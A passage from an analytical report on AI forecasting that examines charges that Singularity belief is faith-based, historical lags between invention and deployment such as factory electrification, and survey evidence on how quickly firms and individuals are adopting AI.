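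The evidence for different parts of Kurzweil's vision varies too. The physicist Max Tegmark, who has warned of the dangers of powerful AI, told AP that the scientific case for transhumanist theories like Kurzweil's is no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife. Someone can agree with him about copying minds into computers and still expect human-level AI, for which there are at least test scores and trends to examine.

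The origins of a belief affect how much its popularity counts as evidence. If people who grew up with stories of judgement and paradise would find the Singularity appealing whether or not it was coming, the number of believers is poor evidence that it is coming. Test results don't have this problem, because an AI model's score in mathematics does not depend on anyone's upbringing.

### The charge of blind faith

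The accusation that matters most for accuracy is fideism, or reliance on faith instead of reason or evidence. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) sets out a framework for classifying people's grounds for believing in important but unseen things, and concludes that neither rational argument nor observation supports belief in the Singularity. The paper does not infer that the Singularity will never happen, only that people who expect it lack good grounds.

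Paul Bello and his colleagues examined an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. Its first premise is that human-level AI will eventually exist unless something prevents it. They objected that this premise is not certain, because human minds might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can. If so, an ordinary computer could never match a human mind.

This is a weak reason to call anyone a fideist. A premise can be uncertain and still have evidence behind it, as most premises about the future do. The transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov replied that decades of cognitive science support treating the brain as a kind of computer, and questioned what basis there was for thinking otherwise. A commenter in the online discussion *[LINK] Charlie Stross* objected that Bringsjord had promised to debunk the arguments for the Singularity, and that people who offer arguments, even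 bad ones, are not relying on faith alone.

Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who popularised the Singularity, conceded that forecasters can rarely test ideas about future technology by experiment, and thought that some entrepreneurs do act partly on faith. He recommended describing several possible futures and watching for signs of each. In 2007 he had given a talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen", which is hard to reconcile with a belief held regardless of evidence.

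Vinge's best-known forecast also had a deadline. In 1993 he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* quotes this prediction and calls the Singularity a "faith-based initiative". By 2023 nobody had built a machine that surpassed human intelligence overall, although it is harder to say whether the means to do so existed. Even if the forecast was wrong, that would not show that he had relied on faith.

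Critics can be too certain as well. Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* (2018) compared the Singularity to a church and claimed that believing in even "mildly human-like AI" required "considerable delusion". This was badly wrong as a forecast of what machines would be able to do, since four years later the public was holding fluent conversations with ChatGPT. The critic may have meant machines with minds, which is still disputed.

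### Do believers ignore failed prophecies?

People who think failed forecasts cannot change believers' minds often cite *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group near Chicago led by Dorothy Martin, who predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, the group had made little effort to win converts before that date. When neither the flood nor the saucers came, the committed members kept their belief and began trying to spread it. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with events.

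*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's main claims are false. Martin and her followers had been seeking recruits for months, and three days before the predicted flood Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing". The group soon broke up after the prophecy failed. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up.

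The researchers also influenced the group they were studying. They and their paid observers made up a third of it, according to The Debrief's *When Prophecy Fails*. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. She produced a better one only after he came back and announced that his doubts had gone. She now said that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

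Some of the problems were visible without the archive. The book counted only eight heavily committed people among the 33 who attended meetings in Michigan, but a year later Festinger wrote that Martin's group of 25 to 30 people had "believed completely" in her messages.

Kelly may overstate his case, as one reader who admitted to being no expert suspected in the online discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*. Kelly accepts that members defended the prophecy for several days, and that Martin and her two closest followers went on believing in messages from aliens after they gave up the prediction. An AI enthusiast could likewise abandon a predicted date without reconsidering the beliefs that led her to choose it.

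Other researchers had already failed to reproduce Festinger's result. *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) cites a 1962 study of a Pentecostal group that did not start recruiting after its prophecy failed, and two studies that found Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after failed prophecies. Kelly concludes that when a prophecy fails, the group most often ends. Scholars had thought most groups survived, partly because those that do are easier to find and study. An influential 1985 review gave five examples of survival, but Kelly reports that two of the groups had broken up immediately, a third had lost many members, and he could not verify the fate of a fourth.

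Some religious groups do persist after a prophecy fails. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) describes a Baha'i sect whose members entered fallout shelters on 29 April 1980 to await a nuclear war, and whose later prophecies also failed. So religious believers vary in how they respond to failure, and people outside religion also carry on after a missed deadline. ITER's builders have missed several dates and still expect their reactor to work, for reasons that other engineers can examine.

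### How to tell faith from forecasting

Moving dates when predictions fail is not a sufficient test of whether a belief is religious. Conway Hall lists five dates that Jehovah's Witnesses have given for the end: 1874, 1914, 1925, 1941 and 1975. *How Prophecy Succeeds* attributes the changes of date more to new readings of biblical chronology than to failed predictions. After a deadline passes, anyone who still believes has to choose a later date or stop naming dates, whatever they think of the evidence.

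It is more revealing to ask whether the failure makes her less sure of her reasons. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the AI methods of the 2020s can produce human-level AI. If they can, she gives an 80 per cent chance that it will arrive by the end of 2035. If they cannot, she gives 10 per cent. She can use Bayes' rule to work out what to believe if it has not arrived by then:

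$$\frac{0.7\times 0.2}{0.7\times 0.2+0.3\times 0.9}\approx 0.34$$

Her confidence in the methods should therefore fall from 70 to about 34 per cent. If she moves her date to 2045 but is still 70 per cent confident, she has not adjusted enough for the delay.

Changes that forecasters make before a deadline are also good evidence against blind faith, because nothing forces them to change. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. The move to later dates is the stronger sign that he responds to evidence, because enthusiasts may welcome any excuse to bring a date forward. His example counts against a general charge of blind faith, but he publishes his forecasts and revises them in public, and other believers may be less careful.

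Kurzweil is harder to judge. He predicted in 2005 that the Singularity would come in 2045, and he still gives that year. Keeping the same date is not necessarily a fault, especially as many other forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than they used to. We can't tell whether his belief depends on evidence without knowing what would have made him change the date.

Forecasters and sceptics can both say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Someone who expects human-level AI by 2035 could name a task that AI should be able to do by 2029, and say how far she would lower her probability if it could not. Vinge complained that people call AI's milestones trivial only after machines have reached them. If a sceptic once thought an olympiad gold medal was decades away, and now says that winning one proves little, he should name a result that would change his mind.

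## Does deployment, not invention, set the pace of progress?

Even a forecaster who is not wishful or religious about a technology can expect it too early if she assumes that an invention will change daily life as soon as it works. Several writers argue that putting inventions to use takes longer than making them and therefore sets the pace of progress. It often does take longer, but whether it sets the pace is harder to test, because people spend much of the time after an invention making further inventions.

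### The case for deployment

The journalist Derek Thompson argues in *Why the Age of American Progress Ended* (The Atlantic, December 2022) that "implementation, not mere invention, determines the pace of progress". He rejects what he calls the "eureka theory of history", in which progress is a series of breakthroughs by extraordinary people.

His main example is smallpox. When Edward Jenner vaccinated an eight-year-old boy in 1796, he protected one person out of about a billion. The Royal Society refused to publish his results, and he needed a London surgeon, Henry Cline, to run trials and vouch for the method. Nobody could keep the vaccine cold on a long voyage, so Spain sent it to the Americas in the bodies of 22 orphaned boys. Doctors vaccinated two of them before the ship sailed, used material from the blisters on their arms to vaccinate two more, and repeated this until they reached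 Venezuela.

Doctors were vaccinating people around the world within ten years of Jenner's paper, but in the 1950s about 60 per cent of people still lived in countries where smallpox was endemic. The World Health Organization eliminated the disease by vaccinating everyone around each outbreak instead of whole populations. It also used a two-pronged needle, invented in 1965, that let each vial of vaccine vaccinate four times as many people. The last natural case occurred in 1977, more than 170 years after Jenner predicted the end of the disease.

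In a video for Big Think, Thompson makes the same argument about penicillin. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, but Thompson says that by 1942 doctors had tried it on only five people because they could not grow enough. An American wartime research programme then found a way to produce it in bulk. Within three years the death rate from bacterial illness among American and British soldiers had fallen by a factor of 18, though other improvements in military medicine may explain part of that.

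Thompson thinks the United States has forgotten this lesson. American researchers built the first modern solar cell in 1954, and by 1980 the country was spending more on solar research than any other. It still lost its lead to Japan, Germany and China, whose governments encouraged companies to make panels and people to buy them. He also blames environmental rules, local opposition and distrust of government for how slowly the country builds. California planned a high-speed railway in 2008, and by the time he wrote, its estimated cost had more than tripled. These cases show that a country can waste its inventions, but Thompson chose them to illustrate his argument, so they cannot show how often deployment matters more than invention.

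The historian David Edgerton had made a broader case in *The Shock of the Old* (2006). He complains that histories of technology focus on when things were invented, although most of what people use at any time is old. The German army of the Second World War, remembered for its tanks and rockets, relied on hundreds of thousands of horses. Edgerton also points out that countries that spent more on research did not generally grow faster. Italy caught up with British incomes in the 1980s while spending much less on research. A country can evidently grow by using other people's inventions, although that growth still depends on invention somewhere.

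The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies a similar idea to national power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries rise by spreading widely useful technologies, such as machine tools and electricity, through their whole economy, rather than by dominating the newest industries, as many scholars think. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this partly to the large American supply of ordinary mechanical engineers.

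Ding's evidence comes mainly from three industrial revolutions, too few to separate the effect of diffusion from that of other advantages, such as America's size. He is also explaining which country gets ahead, and diffusion could decide that even if invention decided how fast the leading countries advanced.

### Why factories gained slowly from electricity

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example of slow deployment in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors supplied only 5 per cent of the power that drove American factory machinery. They took roughly two more decades to reach half.

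Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes a typical steam-powered plant. One engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling. Leather belts connected these to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. All the shafts turned all day, even if the workers needed only one machine.

The first factories to use electricity kept nearly all of this equipment. Their owners replaced the steam engine with a motor that turned the same shafts. They gained little, because fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product. Factories next used each motor to drive a group of machines from a short shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. Even that saving reduced the total cost of production by less than 1 per cent, so the owner of a working steam plant had little reason to scrap it.

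The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

| | Shafts and belts | A motor on each machine |
|---|---|---|
| Position of machines | In rows along the shaft | In the order of the work |
| Moving heavy parts | Belts kept cranes out of most areas | Cranes could run anywhere |
| Buildings | Roofs had to carry the shafts | Roofs could be lighter and have skylights |
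| Speed of machines | Belts slipped and offered few speeds | Speed was steady |
| Breakdowns | Could stop the whole factory | Stopped one machine |

An engineering professor reported in 1901 that factories often produced 20 to 30 per cent more after such a change, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. He was summarising manufacturers' own estimates, which may have been generous, but even half that gain would have been worth far more than the saving in coal.

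Manufacturers could not get these gains by buying motors alone. In 1901 toolmakers did not generally build machines that connected directly to a motor, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range. Small firms had to wait for power companies to offer cheap electricity, which depended on alternating current and the steam turbine. Few manufacturers wanted to write off equipment that still worked, so power companies found it easier to sell to firms building new plants. One shoe factory in Maine still used motor-driven shafts in 1962.

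David also thought that existing plants were the main obstacle. In a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, he attributed much of the delay in productivity gains to factories' slow electrification, which he explained by the "unprofitability of replacing" what they already had.

Electricity's share of factory power rose from under 5 per cent in 1899 to 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. According to figures Devine reproduces, output per hour of work in manufacturing rose by 12 per cent between 1909 and 1919, then by 72 per cent in the following decade. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, link the acceleration to the new electric factories.

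The timing fits, but it does not prove that electricity caused the whole surge. Nobody collected full records of how many factories had given each machine its own motor, and managers were also changing much about how they organised work in the 1920s.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation of this kind can make a useful technology look like a failure at first. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a paper on AI and older technologies. When a firm pays people to redesign its work, statisticians count their wages as a cost but mostly leave the resulting know-how out of the firm's output. Measured productivity therefore falls below its true level. Later the know-how helps the firm produce more, and measured productivity rises above its true level because the statistics omit the investment behind it. On a graph, the dip and recovery look like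 a J.

Suppose a factory's 100 workers make 100 machines a month. If ten of them are assigned to plan a new layout, the other 90 make 90 machines. Measured output per worker falls by 10 per cent, although nobody has become less efficient. Once the new layout is ready, all 100 workers return to production and make 120 machines a month.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure if statisticians had counted the hidden investment that went with computers and software. They inferred that investment partly from companies' stock market values, which also reflect investors' hopes and companies' power to charge high prices, so the estimate is uncertain.

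The J-curve is also easy to misuse as an excuse for poor results, because a worthless technology and a valuable one can look the same while firms are still paying to reorganise. Anyone who offers this explanation should say when productivity will recover and by how much.

### How long technologies take to spread

The best-known measurements of delay come from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies, including steamships, electricity and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and this lag was shorter for newer technologies. A 2008 draft of the paper put the average lag at 47 years and the median at 35, and found that the lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later.

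This "adoption lag" ends when a technology arrives in a country, which may be long before most people there have it. Comin and Hobijn inferred the arrival date from how quickly growth in use was levelling off, since use tends to grow fast at first and then more slowly. In the draft, this method gave usable estimates for 836 of 1,278 country-technology pairs. Most of the other estimates implied that a country had adopted a technology more than a decade before it was invented.

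*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, updated the estimates with newer data. It found an average lag of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average adoption lag, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning machinery | 1779 | 117 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
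| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The speed-up is probably smaller than it looks in the table. The data end in 2023, so a technology invented in 2009 cannot show a lag of more than 14 years, however late some countries eventually adopt it. 4G was also easier to spread than railways because phone companies already had masts and customers. The lags also depend on which invention date is used. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although people were driving electric cars in the 1890s.

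Even so, these problems probably do not explain the whole trend. Comin and Hobijn found nearly the same acceleration among technologies invented before 1950, most of which had many decades to reach late adopters. But the long lags for solar power and electric cars show that recent inventions do not always spread quickly.

Countries can still differ greatly in how much they use a technology after it has arrived. In *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri report that adoption lags in rich and poor countries have become more alike over the past two centuries, while the intensity of use has diverged. They attribute much of the widening income gap in the nineteenth century to differences in adoption lags, and the widening in the twentieth to differences in intensity. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use technologies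 about half as intensively as advanced countries do, except for mobile networks, where the gap has closed.

This is good evidence that slow deployment holds back poor countries, because the inventions they lack already exist elsewhere. It is much weaker evidence about the richest countries, which already use most existing technologies heavily. The data also cover only inventions that many countries adopted, so they cannot show how long the inventions took to appear or how many good ones nobody took up.

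### The adoption curve

Within a country, the share of people or firms using a technology often follows an S-shaped path, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. The economist Zvi Griliches used such curves in 1957 to describe how American farmers took up hybrid corn. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

$$S(t)=\frac{L}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

Here S is the share using the technology in year t, L is the highest share it will ever reach, r is the growth rate, and t₀ is the year in which it reaches half of L. While users are few, their number grows by a nearly constant percentage each year. That percentage then falls as fewer non-users remain.

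If everyone will eventually adopt the technology, L is 1, and the ratio of users to non-users grows at the rate r. At 10 per cent adoption there is one user for every nine non-users, and at 90 per cent there are nine users for every non-user, so the ratio has to grow 81-fold. At a growth rate of 0.2 a year this takes

$$\frac{\ln 81}{0.2}\approx 22\text{ years}$$

Getting from 1 to 10 per cent takes another 12 years beforehand.

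| Years after reaching 1% | Share using the technology |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 30 | 80% |
| 40 | 97% |

A sceptic who checked after ten years, just before the fastest growth, might conclude that hardly anyone wanted the technology. An enthusiast who assumed that the early percentage growth would continue would expect everyone to be using it after 23 years, when only half would be. Factory electrification was slower than in this example. Electricity's share of factory power between 1899 and 1929 implies a growth rate of about 0.14 a year, and at that rate it takes about 31 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent.

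The curve is less useful for forecasting than it looks, because it is hard to estimate the ceiling from early data. A technology with 7 per cent adoption might eventually reach 100 per cent or level off at 10. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the logistic curve no longer fits once researchers measure how much people use a technology as well as how many have adopted it.

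An S-shaped adoption curve also doesn't show what caused the delay. The curve can appear because people wait to see how a product works for their neighbours, or because engineers keep making the product cheaper and better, so that more people find it worth buying each year. In the second case, the pace of adoption depends on further invention.

### Is invention scarce?

The strongest evidence against the deployment view is that new ideas seem to take more and more researchers to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) compared the pace of progress in several fields with the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a computer chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity in the American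 economy as a whole had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

*The Universe Is Stubbornly Non-Linear*, a blog post replying to Thompson, makes a similar claim without data. It argues that people have already made the easy inventions and that electronics has had no comparable breakthrough since the transistor.

Rising costs do not show that invention is the main constraint, because putting ideas to use may be getting harder too. The economist Eli Dourado made this point to Thompson, citing geothermal power projects that need permits more than new science. Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole economy may include some of this difficulty, because they measured research output by productivity growth, which also depends on how fast firms adopt new methods. By that measure, the inventors of the electric motor would have looked unproductive until the 1920s. The figure for computer chips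 is harder to explain this way, because it measures the chips themselves rather than how people used them.

Crawford (2022), who writes about the history of progress, generally agrees with Thompson that what happens after an invention matters. But much of the later work he lists is further invention. Edison's light bulb needed decades of improvement, as well as generators and a power grid. Engineers then had to work out how to serve large regions and balance the load. Telephone companies had to invent ways to route calls. Crawford also lists work closer to the usual meaning of deployment, such as persuading customers to change their habits or updating the law. For example, American regulators set freight charges by type of cargo, which made little sense once everything travelled in identical containers.

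Thompson's own cases are just as mixed. The two-pronged needle and the method of growing penicillin in bulk were both inventions. If they count as deployment because they came after a famous discovery, deployment will always seem to matter more, since only one discovery can be first and any number can follow it.

Deployment can also speed up invention, as it did with solar power. When governments encouraged people to buy panels, manufacturers built more factories and found cheaper ways to make panels. In *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, David describes innovation and diffusion as intertwined, and criticises governments for promoting innovation without considering how their policies affect adoption.

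Some inventions spread quickly because they require few other changes. Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery of X-rays at the end of 1895, and doctors were using them within months. Many laboratories already had the equipment to make X-rays, and doctors could use them to examine broken bones without reorganising a hospital.

In other cases deployment cannot solve the problem, because the necessary invention does not exist. Before Jenner, people in Europe protected themselves against smallpox by deliberately infecting themselves with a small amount of it. This practice, called inoculation, was widespread but killed about one patient in 50. Spreading it further would have saved some lives, but there was no safe method until vaccination. Fusion power today also depends on inventions that do not yet exist.

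### What "main constraint" would have to mean

Testing whether deployment is the main constraint on progress requires deciding where invention ends. Thompson's "implementation" includes what this report calls innovation, adoption and diffusion, as well as some later inventions. A fair test would classify each step before measuring how long it took. In factory electrification, designing a lathe with its own motor would count as invention or innovation, while waiting for an old steam engine to wear out would count as slow adoption. A historian could then estimate how much each contributed to the 40-year delay, although many of the steps overlapped.

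Deployment is the main constraint on progress if extra money and effort would bring more benefit when spent on using existing inventions than on creating new ones. This definition is better than comparing the length of each stage, since a stage can take decades either because nobody tries to shorten it or because it can't be shortened.

Whether deployment or invention sets the pace depends on how widely people already use a technology. If a drug adds a year of life for each patient who takes it but reaches only 10 per cent of those who need it, giving it to everyone who needs it would multiply the benefit by ten. Without wider use, researchers could match that gain only by making the drug ten times as effective. If the drug already reaches 95 per cent of patients, wider use can add only about 5 per cent to the benefit, and any larger gain requires a better drug. The last patients may also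 be much harder and more expensive to reach than the first.

Comin and Hobijn measured delays in adoption after invention, and Bloom and colleagues measured the rising research effort needed to produce new ideas. Neither study compared the two constraints, so both could be right and either constraint could matter more.

The closest thing to a direct test is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to hurry a COVID-19 vaccine into use. Moderna had designed its vaccine within 48 hours of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in early 2020. The government then paid for trials in advance, ordered billions of dollars' worth of doses, funded factory space and spent $347 million to expand the supply of special glass vials. People were getting the first doses before the end of the year, although the *New York Times* had warned in April that a vaccine probably would not come soon, because the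 fastest ever had taken four years.

Extra spending after the initial design almost certainly brought the vaccine forward, so deployment, if it includes testing, was the main constraint in 2020. That would not have been true in 1990, because scientists had not yet done most of the research behind the design. By the autumn of 2021 the obstacle had changed again. The United States had plenty of free vaccine, but tens of millions of adults refused it, which left the country only 36th in the world for vaccination by one estimate.

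The claim that deployment sets the pace of progress is too vague to test unless it is limited to a particular technology, place and date. There is better support for the narrower claim that major inventions have usually taken decades to transform an economy. That delay would also help explain why Wise found predictions of a technology's effects less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

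## Is AI spreading slowly enough to bear this view out?

More people and firms are using AI, but most firms that use it do so for only a few purposes, and few report much effect on their productivity. We would expect this if deployment sets the pace of progress, but also if AI is not yet good enough to change much. If institutions are slow, the economy will take decades to change however good AI becomes, but if AI itself is the obstacle, change could come quickly once it improves.

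### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool whose effects depend on people and institutions, not because they think those effects will be minor. They reject forecasts of a sudden leap to superintelligence.

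Narayanan and Kapoor argue that invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion each have their own speed limits. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides for a talk on their essay.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Costly hardware, and researchers who crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Products have to work reliably, and much of the know-how they need is unwritten |
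| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | People have to change their habits and learn when to trust AI |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Firms have to reorganise, and laws and customs have to change |

Limits on invention matter least to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they say economic change would be slow even if invention could go arbitrarily fast. They point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades, and may now be neglecting other ideas. Such neglect has not visibly slowed progress lately, since AI systems' test scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

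Innovation takes longer when mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero became better than any person at chess by playing against itself for a few hours, because losing a game did no harm. Driverless cars also improved by practising, but they took over two decades because companies could not let them learn by crashing. An AI agent that books the wrong flight does less harm than a car crash, but customers will not tolerate thousands of wrong bookings while it learns.

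Adoption is slowest where errors can ruin lives. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why caution is sensible. It did well in its developer's tests, partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

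These examples show that organisations have good reasons to be slow, but they do not show that institutions cause all of the delay. A court may keep a simple formula because a complex one predicts hardly any better. The sepsis tool did not work, so doctors who ignored it were not delaying a useful technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to move to new work as AI takes over old tasks. If AI can draft contracts for almost nothing, lawyers will earn their living from something else, perhaps from specifying what the AI should do and checking the results. A machine that could do every valuable task of 2025 might therefore be unable to do some of the valuable tasks of 2045.

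"AI as Normal Technology" calls slow change its median expectation but gives no probabilities, so nobody can score its confidence. It also predicts, more narrowly, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. AI models have since roughly matched superforecasters on one test, though critics dispute that result, so this prediction has not failed but looks less safe than it did. The paper makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. That second prediction is harder to test because some experiments ask participants to give a small sum to charity, which people often do anyway.

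### What they have clarified since

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their main claim as a causal one. They say that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when engineers develop it, so society has many chances to influence them. They admit that many readers find this almost tautological. They also say that disappointment with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it.

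That is consistent with their forecast, which never depended on AI ceasing to improve. For the same reason, test scores can neither confirm nor refute the forecast; only evidence about what people do with AI can. The forecasters accept that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

Self-improving AI has become a more prominent exception to their argument. In 2025 they said the argument would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, and admitted only in a footnote that this would make them more likely to be wrong. In a lecture the next year, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said at the outset that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improving AI as an example. He does not expect any laboratory achievement to put everyone suddenly out of work.

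Slow diffusion also offers little protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026 that an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt AI. They argue instead that society can strengthen its defences against misuse. Their forecast that change will take decades therefore applies to jobs and economic growth, not to every effect AI might have.

### Access, use and output

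People who disagree about how fast AI is spreading often cite different kinds of figures.

| Kind of figure | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Access | People who could open ChatGPT today | Whether they do |
| Use | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | How much they used it, and for what |
| Depth of use | Share of working hours spent using AI | Whether the work improved |
| Spending | AI developers' revenue | What the buyers got for their money |
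| Output | Programs released, or sales per employee | Whether AI caused the change |

AI has spread quickly when measured by use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, reached about 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts self-reported use in the United States at 62 per cent in May 2026.

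ChatGPT is the most quoted case. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that it gained 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of these people were only curious, and that a year later it had apparently grown to only 200 million. But growth then picked up, and in October 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. These counts may not be strictly comparable, but they show that ChatGPT was more than a fad. However, someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who works with it all day.

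AI's spread looks less impressive when measured by depth of use. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but according to figures that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If AI made those hours 25 per cent more productive, overall productivity would rise by between 0.1 and 0.9 per cent. They argue that on a fair comparison AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer, which cost far more to try. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens calls such choices of measure "somewhat twisted" and adds that a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it. The share of people who use AI and the amount they use it are both legitimate measures, but of different things.

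Even free and immediate access did not guarantee use. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent used them on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the low figure as evidence of slow diffusion, but the later rise shows that a product change can sometimes remove an obstacle to use very quickly.

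### What firms report

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that in a large US Census Bureau survey, 18 per cent of firms said they used AI in at least one part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms tend to be large, so they employed 32 per cent of workers. Firms expected the share of firms using AI to reach 22 per cent within six months. They were nearly right, as the share rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

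If that growth continued along an S-shaped curve towards 100 per cent, AI would take about 12 years to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of firms. Electricity took about 31 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of factory power. The AI estimate is rough, since rounding in the two percentages alone could put it anywhere from 9 to 16 years, and adoption may level off well below 100 per cent. The two measures also differ, because the AI figure counts firms that use any AI, while the electricity figure tracks how much of their power factories drew from electric motors. Even so, first use of AI seems to be spreading over one or two decades rather than several.

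Wording strongly affects these figures. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used an earlier Census question, about AI "in producing goods and services", and estimated in November 2025 that firms using AI in this way employed only 11 per cent of workers. Marketing and bookkeeping may not count as producing goods and services, which probably explains most of the gap between 11 and 32 per cent. Mint also reported that adoption was falling at the largest firms. Later surveys show growth, so it was probably too early to conclude that demand had peaked.

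Most firms that have adopted AI still use it narrowly. In the Census data, 57 per cent of them used it in three or fewer areas, most often sales and marketing. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes an August 2026 Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small firms. The share using AI had risen from 77 to 86 per cent in a year, but only 18 per cent of the users had fully integrated it into their main operations. All the firms had taken a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they may be keener on AI than most.

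The effects on output have been small. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news report, covers a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, 89 per cent reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and the average gain in sales per employee was 0.29 per cent. More than 90 per cent reported no effect on employment. The executives used AI for about 1.5 hours a week.

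The firms expected an average productivity gain of 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Klement observes in *High hopes* that optimists and sceptics can both find support in these answers. The expected gain is about five times as large as the last one, but the large gains are still in the future. Some of the expected gain may be wishful thinking, and 60 per cent of the firms expected no effect.

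Small firms seem more pleased with AI. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 44 per cent said that AI had helped them financially and 27 per cent had noticed no effect. Firms with growing sales used AI more, but this may be because successful firms have more money and time to experiment. In August 2026 the consultancy McKinsey found that more large firms were expanding their use of AI agents than a year earlier, but the share reporting an effect on profit had not changed.

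Developers' revenue is harder to reconcile with slow adoption. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion a year by July 2026. Customers do not spend that much out of curiosity alone, though some of the money may go on experiments they later abandon. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that Anthropic sold shares to the public that November. Listed companies have to publish audited accounts, so its revenue will become easier to check.

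### Why more code has not meant as much more software

Programmers offer the best test of whether heavy use of AI leads to more output, because they adopted it early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who did not.

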